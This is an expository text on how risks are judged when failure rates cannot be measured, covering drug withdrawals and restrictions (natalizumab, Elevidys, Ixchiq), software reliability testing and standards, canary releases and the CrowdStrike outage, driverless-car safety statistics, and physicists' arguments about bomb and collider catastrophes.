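Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis by keeping immune cells out of the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on the first year of results from two-year trials. Three months later, Biogen Idec and Elan stopped selling it because patients in the trials had developed *progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables.

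Investigators then examined about 3,100 people who had taken the drug in trials and confirmed three cases, two of them fatal. They estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

In one of the main trials, 17% of patients on natalizumab had a lasting increase in disability over two years, compared with 29% on placebo. For every 1,000 patients treated, the drug prevented this in about 120 and caused about one case of PML, a brain infection that is often fatal. Patients told an FDA advisory committee in March 2006 that they wanted the choice, and the committee voted unanimously to bring the drug back. The FDA approved its return in June.

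Natalizumab returned to the market under a restricted program called TOUCH. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centers and patients must all enroll. Staff check for new neurological symptoms before each monthly infusion, and doctors report on each patient every six months. The label also warned against combining it with other drugs that suppress the immune system.

Even with the program in place, 212 of about 99,600 patients worldwide had developed PML by February 2012, or 2.1 per 1,000, according to a study by Bloomgren and colleagues. That is twice the first estimate of 1 in 1,000, but within its range of uncertainty. Three cases had been too few to show which patients were most at risk, but following this many patients made it possible. The risk was about 0.09 per 1,000 for people with no antibodies to the virus that causes PML, and 11 per 1,000 for people who had antibodies, had taken immunosuppressants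 and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. Doctors can now test for the antibodies and advise each patient accordingly.

### The Elevidys dispute

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a rare genetic disease that mainly affects boys. It destroys muscle and usually kills in early adulthood. Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a single infusion of a modified virus carrying a gene for a shortened form of the muscle protein that patients lack.

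The FDA approved it in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could walk, under accelerated approval. That route allows a drug onto the market based on an effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case production of the shortened protein, while the company tests for the benefit itself. The follow-up trial missed its main goal. After a year, treated boys scored only 0.65 points better than untreated boys on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The treated boys did better on some secondary measures, such as the time taken to stand up.

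In June 2024 the FDA gave the gene therapy Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA center responsible for gene therapies, overruled the agency's reviewers. In a memo quoted by BioPharma Dive, he wrote, "I come to a different conclusion regarding the overall interpretation of the data."

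Safety evidence was especially limited for patients who could not walk. One of the main studies, which the FDA cited in its 2024 decision, treated only eight of them. With no deaths among eight patients, a study can rule out only a fatal risk above 31%.

Two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, a Sarepta gene therapy. Their deaths became public in March and June 2025, and in June Sarepta stopped shipments for patients who could not walk. A third person then died of liver failure in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, including those for patients who could walk, and the company refused.

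In a letter to families the next day, Sarepta (2025) argued that there was no new safety information about patients who could walk. The third death involved a different disease, dose and manufacturing process. The company wanted the choice to remain with patients, families and their doctors.

Sarepta soon gave in and paused shipments, but on July 28 the FDA told it to resume them for patients who could walk. The agency had concluded that Elevidys did not cause the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* noted that this explanation did not address the three deaths behind the original request. Opposition from patients seems to have influenced the reversal.

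Sarepta's own figures, reported in Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta shares more Elevidys safety data*, allow a rough comparison of the two groups. Of 1,043 people treated worldwide, 659 were US patients treated after the first approval.

| US patients | Number treated | Hospitalized for acute liver injury |
|---|---|---|
| Could walk | 552 | 5.8% |
| Could not walk | 107 | 8.4% |

Two of at least 107 patients who could not walk died, a rate of up to 1.9%. Treatment had not been proven to improve their movement, so the case for stopping it was strong. No patients who could walk died, but at most 936 of them had been treated worldwide, so the absence of deaths rules out only a fatal risk above about 0.3%. The difference in hospital admissions between the two groups could also be due to chance. By the reasoning behind Hy's law, liver injury in 5.8% of patients is a warning that some of them could eventually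 die.

On November 14, 2025, the FDA removed approval of Sarepta's treatment for patients who could not walk and added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about liver failure (FDA, 2025). The new label advises weekly liver tests for at least three months and staying near a suitable medical facility for two months. Sarepta must also follow about 200 treated patients for a year. That study should measure liver injury well, but even if no patient died, it could rule out only a fatal risk above 1.5%.

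Sarepta is now testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can protect the liver in about 25 patients who cannot walk. Sarepta (2025) said that after reviewing the results, it would decide with the FDA whether to resume sales to this group. Sarepta (2026) expected in August to finish enrollment by the end of the year and to have 12-week results in early 2027. If nobody dies, the trial will rule out only a risk of death above 11%, so any decision to resume sales will depend on milder signs of liver damage.

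### Two answers on Ixchiq

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne infection that rarely kills but can cause joint pain for months or years. Ixchiq, a vaccine made by the French company Valneva, contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in November 2023 because recipients produced antibodies likely to protect them. About 3,500 people had received it in trials.

In 2025 French authorities offered a chikungunya vaccine to older residents of Réunion, an island in the Indian Ocean, during a large outbreak. Some recipients developed severe illness resembling chikungunya, and a few died. In May, European regulators suspended the vaccine's use in people aged 65 and over while they investigated, and US officials recommended pausing it for people aged 60 and over.

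European regulators lifted their restriction in July but advised doctors to give the vaccine only to people at significant risk of infection, after weighing the benefits and risks for each person. The FDA ended its pause in early August but suspended the US license on August 22, after further reports of serious illness. It cited three deaths and more than 20 hospital admissions. In one fatal case of brain inflammation, laboratories had found the vaccine virus in the patient's spinal fluid. The FDA concluded that under most plausible scenarios the vaccine's benefits did not outweigh its risks.

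Valneva replied that the new cases resembled those already reported and it would keep the vaccine available elsewhere as outbreaks spread. In January 2026 it withdrew its US license application.

People had received roughly 40,000 doses of the vaccine by mid-2025. If it caused all three deaths, the risk of death was about 1 in 13,000, and trials of 3,500 people had a 76% chance of including no such death. The risk was probably higher than that for frail older people and lower for everyone else.

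Both regulators made defensible decisions, because they were protecting different people. Residents of Réunion had a substantial chance of infection during an outbreak. Most American travelers had a very small chance, and they could take Vimkunya, a chikungunya vaccine without live virus that the FDA had approved in February 2025. It is harder to explain why the FDA let older adults receive the live-virus vaccine again and then suspended it for everyone within about two weeks.

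### Learning the risk after release

Trials cannot find the rarest harms, so regulators approve many medicines with conditions and keep collecting evidence. The FDA can require further studies, or a *registry* that follows everyone who takes a drug. Since 2007 it has also had legal authority to require a *risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, which may restrict a drug to certified doctors and pharmacies or to patients who have regular tests.

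Restrictions can do harm by keeping patients from a useful drug. Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other drugs have not helped, but it can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. For years, US pharmacists could not dispense it without recorded blood tests. The FDA dropped that requirement in 2025, concluding that it was limiting access and that doctors could monitor patients without it.

Conditional release works only if someone notices the harm. Most US monitoring starts with voluntary reports, and most reactions are never reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Doctors report serious reactions more often, but if they reported one death in ten and regulators acted after three reports, a reaction that kills 1 in 10,000 patients would cause about 30 deaths among 300,000 patients before regulators acted.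 Registries such as TOUCH catch far more cases because staff ask every patient.

Doctors must also connect the harm to the drug. This was fairly easy with PML, which is extremely rare in people with healthy immune systems, and with Ixchiq, once laboratories had identified the vaccine virus. It was much harder with rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, because heart attacks were already common among its users. No doctor could tell which ones the drug had caused, so individual reports could not have settled the question. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, five years after approval, when a placebo-controlled trial confirmed the danger. Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

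Finally, somebody must be able to stop the harm. A doctor can stop monthly infusions of natalizumab at the first symptom, although some patients will still die. Nobody can remove Elevidys after the infusion, so monitoring can only help doctors treat liver damage earlier. Regulators can still protect future patients by halting sales, as the CDC in effect did with RotaShield after about 1.5 million doses. They can do this because fatal drug reactions usually happen one patient at a time, whereas the first accident at a chemical works could kill 1,000 people before anyone had any warning.

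## How do software teams release code whose failure odds they cannot measure?

Software controls aircraft, chemical plants, trains and cars, but its developers usually cannot measure how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Engineers on safety-critical projects therefore follow prescribed methods for writing and checking code. Commercial teams release code to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks. In this section, a catastrophe is a software failure that kills people or, for a commercial product, stops a large share of customers' systems at once. Engineers express the probability of a catastrophe per hour of operation, per use of a safety system or per user.

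### The limits of testing

As with aircraft, a team needs 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours to support a claim that its code fails less than once in a billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

Two 1993 papers examined whether a team could support such a claim with less testing, and both concluded that it could not. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one copy would run for about 1.14 million years before the first failure.

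They also examined the *reliability growth model*, a shortcut that predicts a program's future failure rate from how fast the rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

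Debugging slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester will almost never find one of these faults, but together they can still make a program unsafe.

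Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean test implies about the future. If a team starts with no relevant knowledge and the program runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To get even odds of another billion hours, the team must first observe a billion hours without failure. Prior knowledge could shorten the test, but not by much unless it is very strong. A team that tests for 1,000 hours and claims a median time to failure of a million hours must have been nearly that confident in the program before testing began.

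All these calculations treat failures as random events. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that software given the same inputs in the same state always does the same thing. Suppose a program mishandles February 29. If it had started on March 1, 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours before failing on February 29, 2020. A million copies running for an hour each would probably have missed the fault too. Littlewood and Strigini's approach is still reasonable where inputs arrive unpredictably, as in a flight computer. But even 340,000 years without a failure would prove little unless the test conditions matched real use.

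### Why separately written programs fail together

*N-version programming* applies the redundancy of an aircraft's computers to software: separate teams write the same program, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

Testing could never show a figure that low directly, so the claim rests on the assumption of independence.

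In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same missile-defense program without discussing it. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent.

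The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points form a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that versions of a program can fail together even when their programmers have no contact, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly.

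Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small program, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), giving the same specification to AI coding agents and testing 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios never failed.

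A million tests without a failure do not show that a trio would fail only once in a billion hours. Knight and Leveson suggested that a real radar might meet an unusual input like those in the tests once every ten minutes. At that pace, passing a million tests would only rule out failure rates above about 2 in 100,000 per hour.

Butler and Finelli explain why a longer experiment would not help much. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a century-long test would still have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. The team would then assume independence and underestimate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

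### What IEC 61508 requires

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical reactor when it overheats. It sets four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with a band of allowed failure rates. The limits are per hour for systems that work continuously or have to act about once a year or more, and per demand for systems that have to act less often. The table also gives the failure-free record needed to support the stricter end of each band with 95% confidence.

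| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 |

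Engineers choose the level by working backward from an acceptable accident rate. Suppose a reactor overheats once a year and its owner will accept an explosion from that cause at most once in 200 years. The shutdown system may then fail on no more than 1 in 200 demands, which is SIL 2. A team could simulate 3,000 realistic overheating events, so testing can support the 1-in-200 figure, but it can't support the figure for train signaling software that must meet SIL 4 while running continuously.

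Engineers can use component records to calculate how often the hardware will fail. For software, the standard instead prescribes development methods that become stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes several. At every level, the standard highly recommends programming languages that let tools catch errors automatically, and a team that uses something else must explain why. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, it also highly recommends automated analysis of error-prone code. The aim is to make design faults so rare that they hardly affect the system's overall failure rate.

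Nobody has shown that these methods deliver the failure rates in the table. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects and the team knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next program misses its target. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, avoids the problem by attaching no failure rate to its levels, as described in the section on aircraft. That seems more honest, but an engineer calculating the whole system's failure rate then has to leave software out.

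The methods also assume that people can specify what a program should do and review how it works. A trained model gets its behavior from data, and engineers cannot inspect it line by line, so Lundteigen concludes that the current edition, from 2010, doesn't permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. The 61508 Association expects the next edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

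### Error budgets and canary releases

Most commercial software has no prescribed integrity level. Its developers accept that some releases will fail, and they try to limit the damage from each failure.

Many companies follow a system that Google popularized. A team sets a reliability target for its service, such as answering 99.9% of requests over four weeks. The remaining 0.1% is its *error budget*. If requests arrive evenly, a complete outage of 40 minutes would use up the budget. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team must investigate any single incident that consumes more than 20% of the budget, or about eight minutes of outage in this example. Once a team has used up its budget, it normally stops releasing features and ships only urgent fixes. Google Cloud (2018) describes such a freeze as a last resort.

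A team with an error budget counts the failures that have already happened and slows releases when there are too many. Unlike the risk thresholds in earlier sections, this doesn't require anyone to predict the chance of failure. Focusing on releases makes sense because changes cause about 70% of Google's outages.

A cautious release usually goes through these steps:

1. Automated tests check the new code before any customer receives it.
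2. The team gives the new version to a small share of users, called the *canary*. Everyone else keeps the old version and serves as the control group.
3. Monitoring software compares errors, crashes and delays in the two groups.
4. If the canary does clearly worse, the release system automatically restores the old version. This is a *rollback*.
5. If it does as well, the team extends the release in stages, perhaps to 1%, 10% and then 50% of users, and waits at each stage for problems to appear.
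6. Throughout, the system limits how many data centers or regions one change can reach at a time, so that a fault the canary missed cannot disable all of them together.

According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a canary is useful only if it reliably catches bad releases without also stopping good ones. How well it does this depends on how many users it includes. If a new version crashes for 1 in 10,000 users, the chance that at least one of *n* canary users has the crash is 1 − 0.9999^*n*.

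| Users in the canary | Chance of at least one crash | Average number of users affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 46,000 | 99% | 4.6 |

Suppose a new version of an app has a fault that crashes it for one in 10,000 users. Releasing that version to 10 million users at once would crash it for about 1,000 of them. A canary release, which goes to a small group first, would probably reveal the fault after about three crashes if the group had 30,000 users.

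As with drug side effects, a fault is much harder to detect if it looks like a problem that is already common. If 1 in 1,000 users already had crashes with the old version, the team would need about 1.6 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra crashes caused by the fault, so a small canary release would almost certainly miss it.

*Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen of CloudKitchens, argues that canaries may become more important as AI writes more code and people have less time to review each change. CloudKitchens uses canaries for more than 80% of its service releases.

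### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. In 2024 the company updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program after extensive testing, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files describing new kinds of attack for the program to look for. Because attackers move quickly, the company sent these files to all customers at once, and customers could not delay the files.

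At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released an update file for its security software, Falcon. The file required Falcon to examine 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

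In March, CrowdStrike had stress-tested the feature that the file used, and it had since released four similar files without trouble. But the tests and the earlier files had all allowed any value in the 21st field, so Falcon had never needed to read it. A separate checking program approved the new file because it was built on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. CrowdStrike relied on these checks and the earlier releases, and did not try the new file on a working computer before releasing it. Even if the earlier files had been independent trials, four successes would have ruled out only a failure rate above 53%.

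A canary of 100 machines would have exposed the fault in CrowdStrike's update, because the file crashed nearly every computer that loaded it, usually within minutes. Rollback failed because many of those computers crashed on every restart before they could download the correction. Technicians had to delete the file by hand on each one. It took CrowdStrike until July 29 to get about 99% of its Windows customers' machines back online.

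In its root cause analysis that August, CrowdStrike said it had corrected the checking program, added a safeguard against reading past the supplied values and expanded its tests. It also began releasing these files in stages, starting with its own computers, and gave customers control over when they receive them. Staging temporarily leaves some customers without the latest protection, but for most attacks an hour's delay does little harm compared with exposing every customer to an untested file.

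### Can driverless cars prove that they are safe?

Driverless cars are unusual because companies can collect enough evidence on the road to compare the software's safety with a human driver's. That standard is far less demanding than aviation's. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, which at 30 miles an hour is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or some 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

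Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, used this rate to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers would take

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, since the cars would have to be in roughly 96 fatal crashes first.

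A large taxi service can drive 275 million miles much faster. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, including about 31 million in the previous three months. At that pace, a fleet would reach 275 million in a little over two years.

Waymo's 127 million miles were too few to show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 1.4 deaths on average, with a 25% chance of none. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both, another vehicle hit the Waymo car.

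Less severe crashes are common enough to allow a clearer comparison. Waymo's researchers found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo has an interest in the result, but insurance claims show a similar reduction. A joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. It is weaker evidence about driving in snow or new cities, or about other companies' cars.

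Daniels and Tudor argue that any change to a program should restart the count unless its developers can justify keeping the earlier data. Waymo updates its software regularly, so its record covers many versions. Using only the latest version's data would discard most of the evidence, but using all the data assumes that no update made the cars much worse.

A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Several happened after the company had updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo then recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. Nobody was hurt, so the problem did not show up in injury statistics. The school district found it because its buses had cameras.

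### When staged release works

Releasing in stages works only if early failures are small, visible and reversible. If a fault killed 1 in 10,000 users, it would kill about three people in the canary group of 30,000 before anyone noticed. A fault triggered by a date would go undetected through every earlier stage and then affect all users at once.

The people who can stop a release must also be able to see its failures. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. When California's regulators learned of it, they suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise took its whole fleet off the road.

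Rolling back an update can restore the old program, but it cannot undo an injury or retrieve data that thieves have copied. AI companies that release models in stages face a similar limit, as a later section describes. They can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, but not one that other people have already downloaded.

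## How far can a very small probability estimate be trusted?

Staged release does not help against a disaster that would leave nobody to learn from it. The decision then depends on a calculation, which may be wrong. This possibility, called *model uncertainty*, can matter more than the estimate itself when the estimate is very small. Physicists have faced this problem when deciding whether an experiment could destroy the world. In this section, a catastrophe is an event that ends human life, and its probability usually covers one bomb test or the planned running time of one particle collider.

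### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. The overall risk must include the case where it is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if there is one, the formula gives

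(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The overall risk is about one in a million, or 1,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining the original calculation would barely change the total, even if it lowered the report's figure to zero.

Doubt about the estimate raises the total risk here because the true risk can't be much lower than one in a billion but could be much higher. Larger estimates are less sensitive to this doubt. For the product team with a 0.5% risk, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the analysis would raise the total only to 0.6%, even if a flaw made disaster certain. But if the team's methods are new, the chance of a flaw might be 10%. If the risk of disaster given a flaw were also 10%, the total would be 1.45%, nearly three times the original estimate.

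The hardest input to justify is the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. The other two inputs in the table are the same as in the one-in-a-billion example.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Critics say this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the overall risk is about one in 10 million, which is 100 times that figure.

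### How often published arguments fail

Ord and colleagues start their estimate of the chance of a flaw with retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Smaller errors are far more common. One study found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and hospital studies imply that 1–2% of drug doses are wrong.

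Rates of retraction and statistical error don't measure how often a physics safety report reaches the wrong conclusion. Retractions miss many serious flaws, but they also include cases of misconduct, which made up over a third of them in one study. Most of the statistical mistakes came from rounding or copying, and a rounding error rarely changes whether an experiment is judged safe. A report on whether an experiment could destroy the Earth also gets more checking than an ordinary paper. The evidence makes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw plausible, but it gives no figure for the chance of disaster if the report is flawed.

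Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws separately in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of Castle Bravo, a US hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, understood the theory but left an important reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

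Omissions like these also help explain why shuttle managers' estimates and some core-damage predictions matched the actual record so poorly. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) cites the view that reactors normally fail for reasons nobody anticipated.

### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, Manhattan Project scientists building the first atomic bombs asked whether an explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller analyzed the question in a report completed after the first test. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, even under extreme assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. At the temperature where the margin was smallest,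 the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and another source of energy loss added to the margin.

The report gave no probability. The famous figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the project. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts that Compton said he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation showed it was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

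Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, rejected Compton's number. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a letter in which he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe had been more guarded soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

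Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, agrees that Compton's number could not have come from the analysis. But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton did regard three in a million as roughly the limit of acceptable risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

Konopinski and his co-authors were more careful than either man's later remarks suggest. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that a reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. George Kistiakowsky, one of the project's senior chemists, did misjudge the bomb's yield. He expected about 1 kiloton from the first test, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) gives the measured yield as 18.6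 kilotons. That mistake did not undermine the case against ignition, which held at any temperature the bomb could produce.

### The Brookhaven bounds

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The main worry was the *strangelet*, a hypothetical particle of strange matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it converted the whole Earth.

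Two groups of physicists argued that natural collisions similar to those planned at RHIC, a particle collider, showed the risk of catastrophe was small. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years, and it is still there. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, estimates that iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at relevant energies. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz relied on exploding stars. Dangerous strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter, would eventually fall into stars and destroy them if they were made in space, and astronomers see too few explosions for this to happen often.

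Both groups derived upper bounds on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years of operation. The expected deaths below are those bounds multiplied by a world population of six billion.

| Source of bound | Upper bound on risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues' first draft, most cautious assumptions | About 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
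| Jaffe and colleagues' revision, most cautious assumptions | About 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the true risk equaled their bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. Jaffe and colleagues wrote in their first draft that even their bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

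Kent objected that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad if the expected number of deaths is the same. He started from a British limit on radiation risks, which allows a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that typically kills about five people. He scaled this to an accident that would kill the whole world population and got a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. When he also counted the loss of future generations, the limit fell to 10⁻²².

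Alvaro de Rujula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His objection is fair if the result is treated as a forecast, because the true risk could be zero, as Kent stressed. But Kent did the calculation to test whether the bound alone was reassuring enough, and showed that it was not.

Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions after Kent's criticism and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They based their case for safety on theory instead, saying that RHIC could be dangerous only if several independent, well-supported arguments all failed. Kent accepted that this might be defensible. But he complained that the government had approved RHIC partly because of the first draft, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again.

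### Black holes at CERN

The next dispute was about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by the European laboratory CERN. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a legal study of the controversy, traces how the safety argument changed.

In 1999, the RHIC reviewers dismissed black holes because gravity between particles was far too weak to form one, and they thought it "pointless to attempt refinements" to so large a margin. Two years later, other physicists calculated that the LHC might make a black hole every second if space has hidden extra dimensions. A CERN panel replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through *Hawking radiation*, which most physicists accept but nobody has observed. By 2004, William Unruh, whose own work had supported the effect, had called it an open question in a co-written paper, though he later said that physics would have to be very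 strange for the effect not to occur.

In CERN's next review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues relied much more on cosmic rays. They calculated that cosmic rays have already caused as many collisions of LHC energy on Earth as about 100,000 complete LHC programs would. However, a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any black hole it made would move fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the LHC's head-on collisions might be slow enough to stay.

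Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano studied white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. They identified eight that should have been destroyed long ago if such black holes were dangerous, and concluded that there was no risk "of any significance". Ellis and colleagues restated this as "no conceivable danger", and the reviewing committee wrote that the evidence excluded "any possibility" of danger. Johnson notes that the claim grew stronger at each step although the evidence stayed the same.

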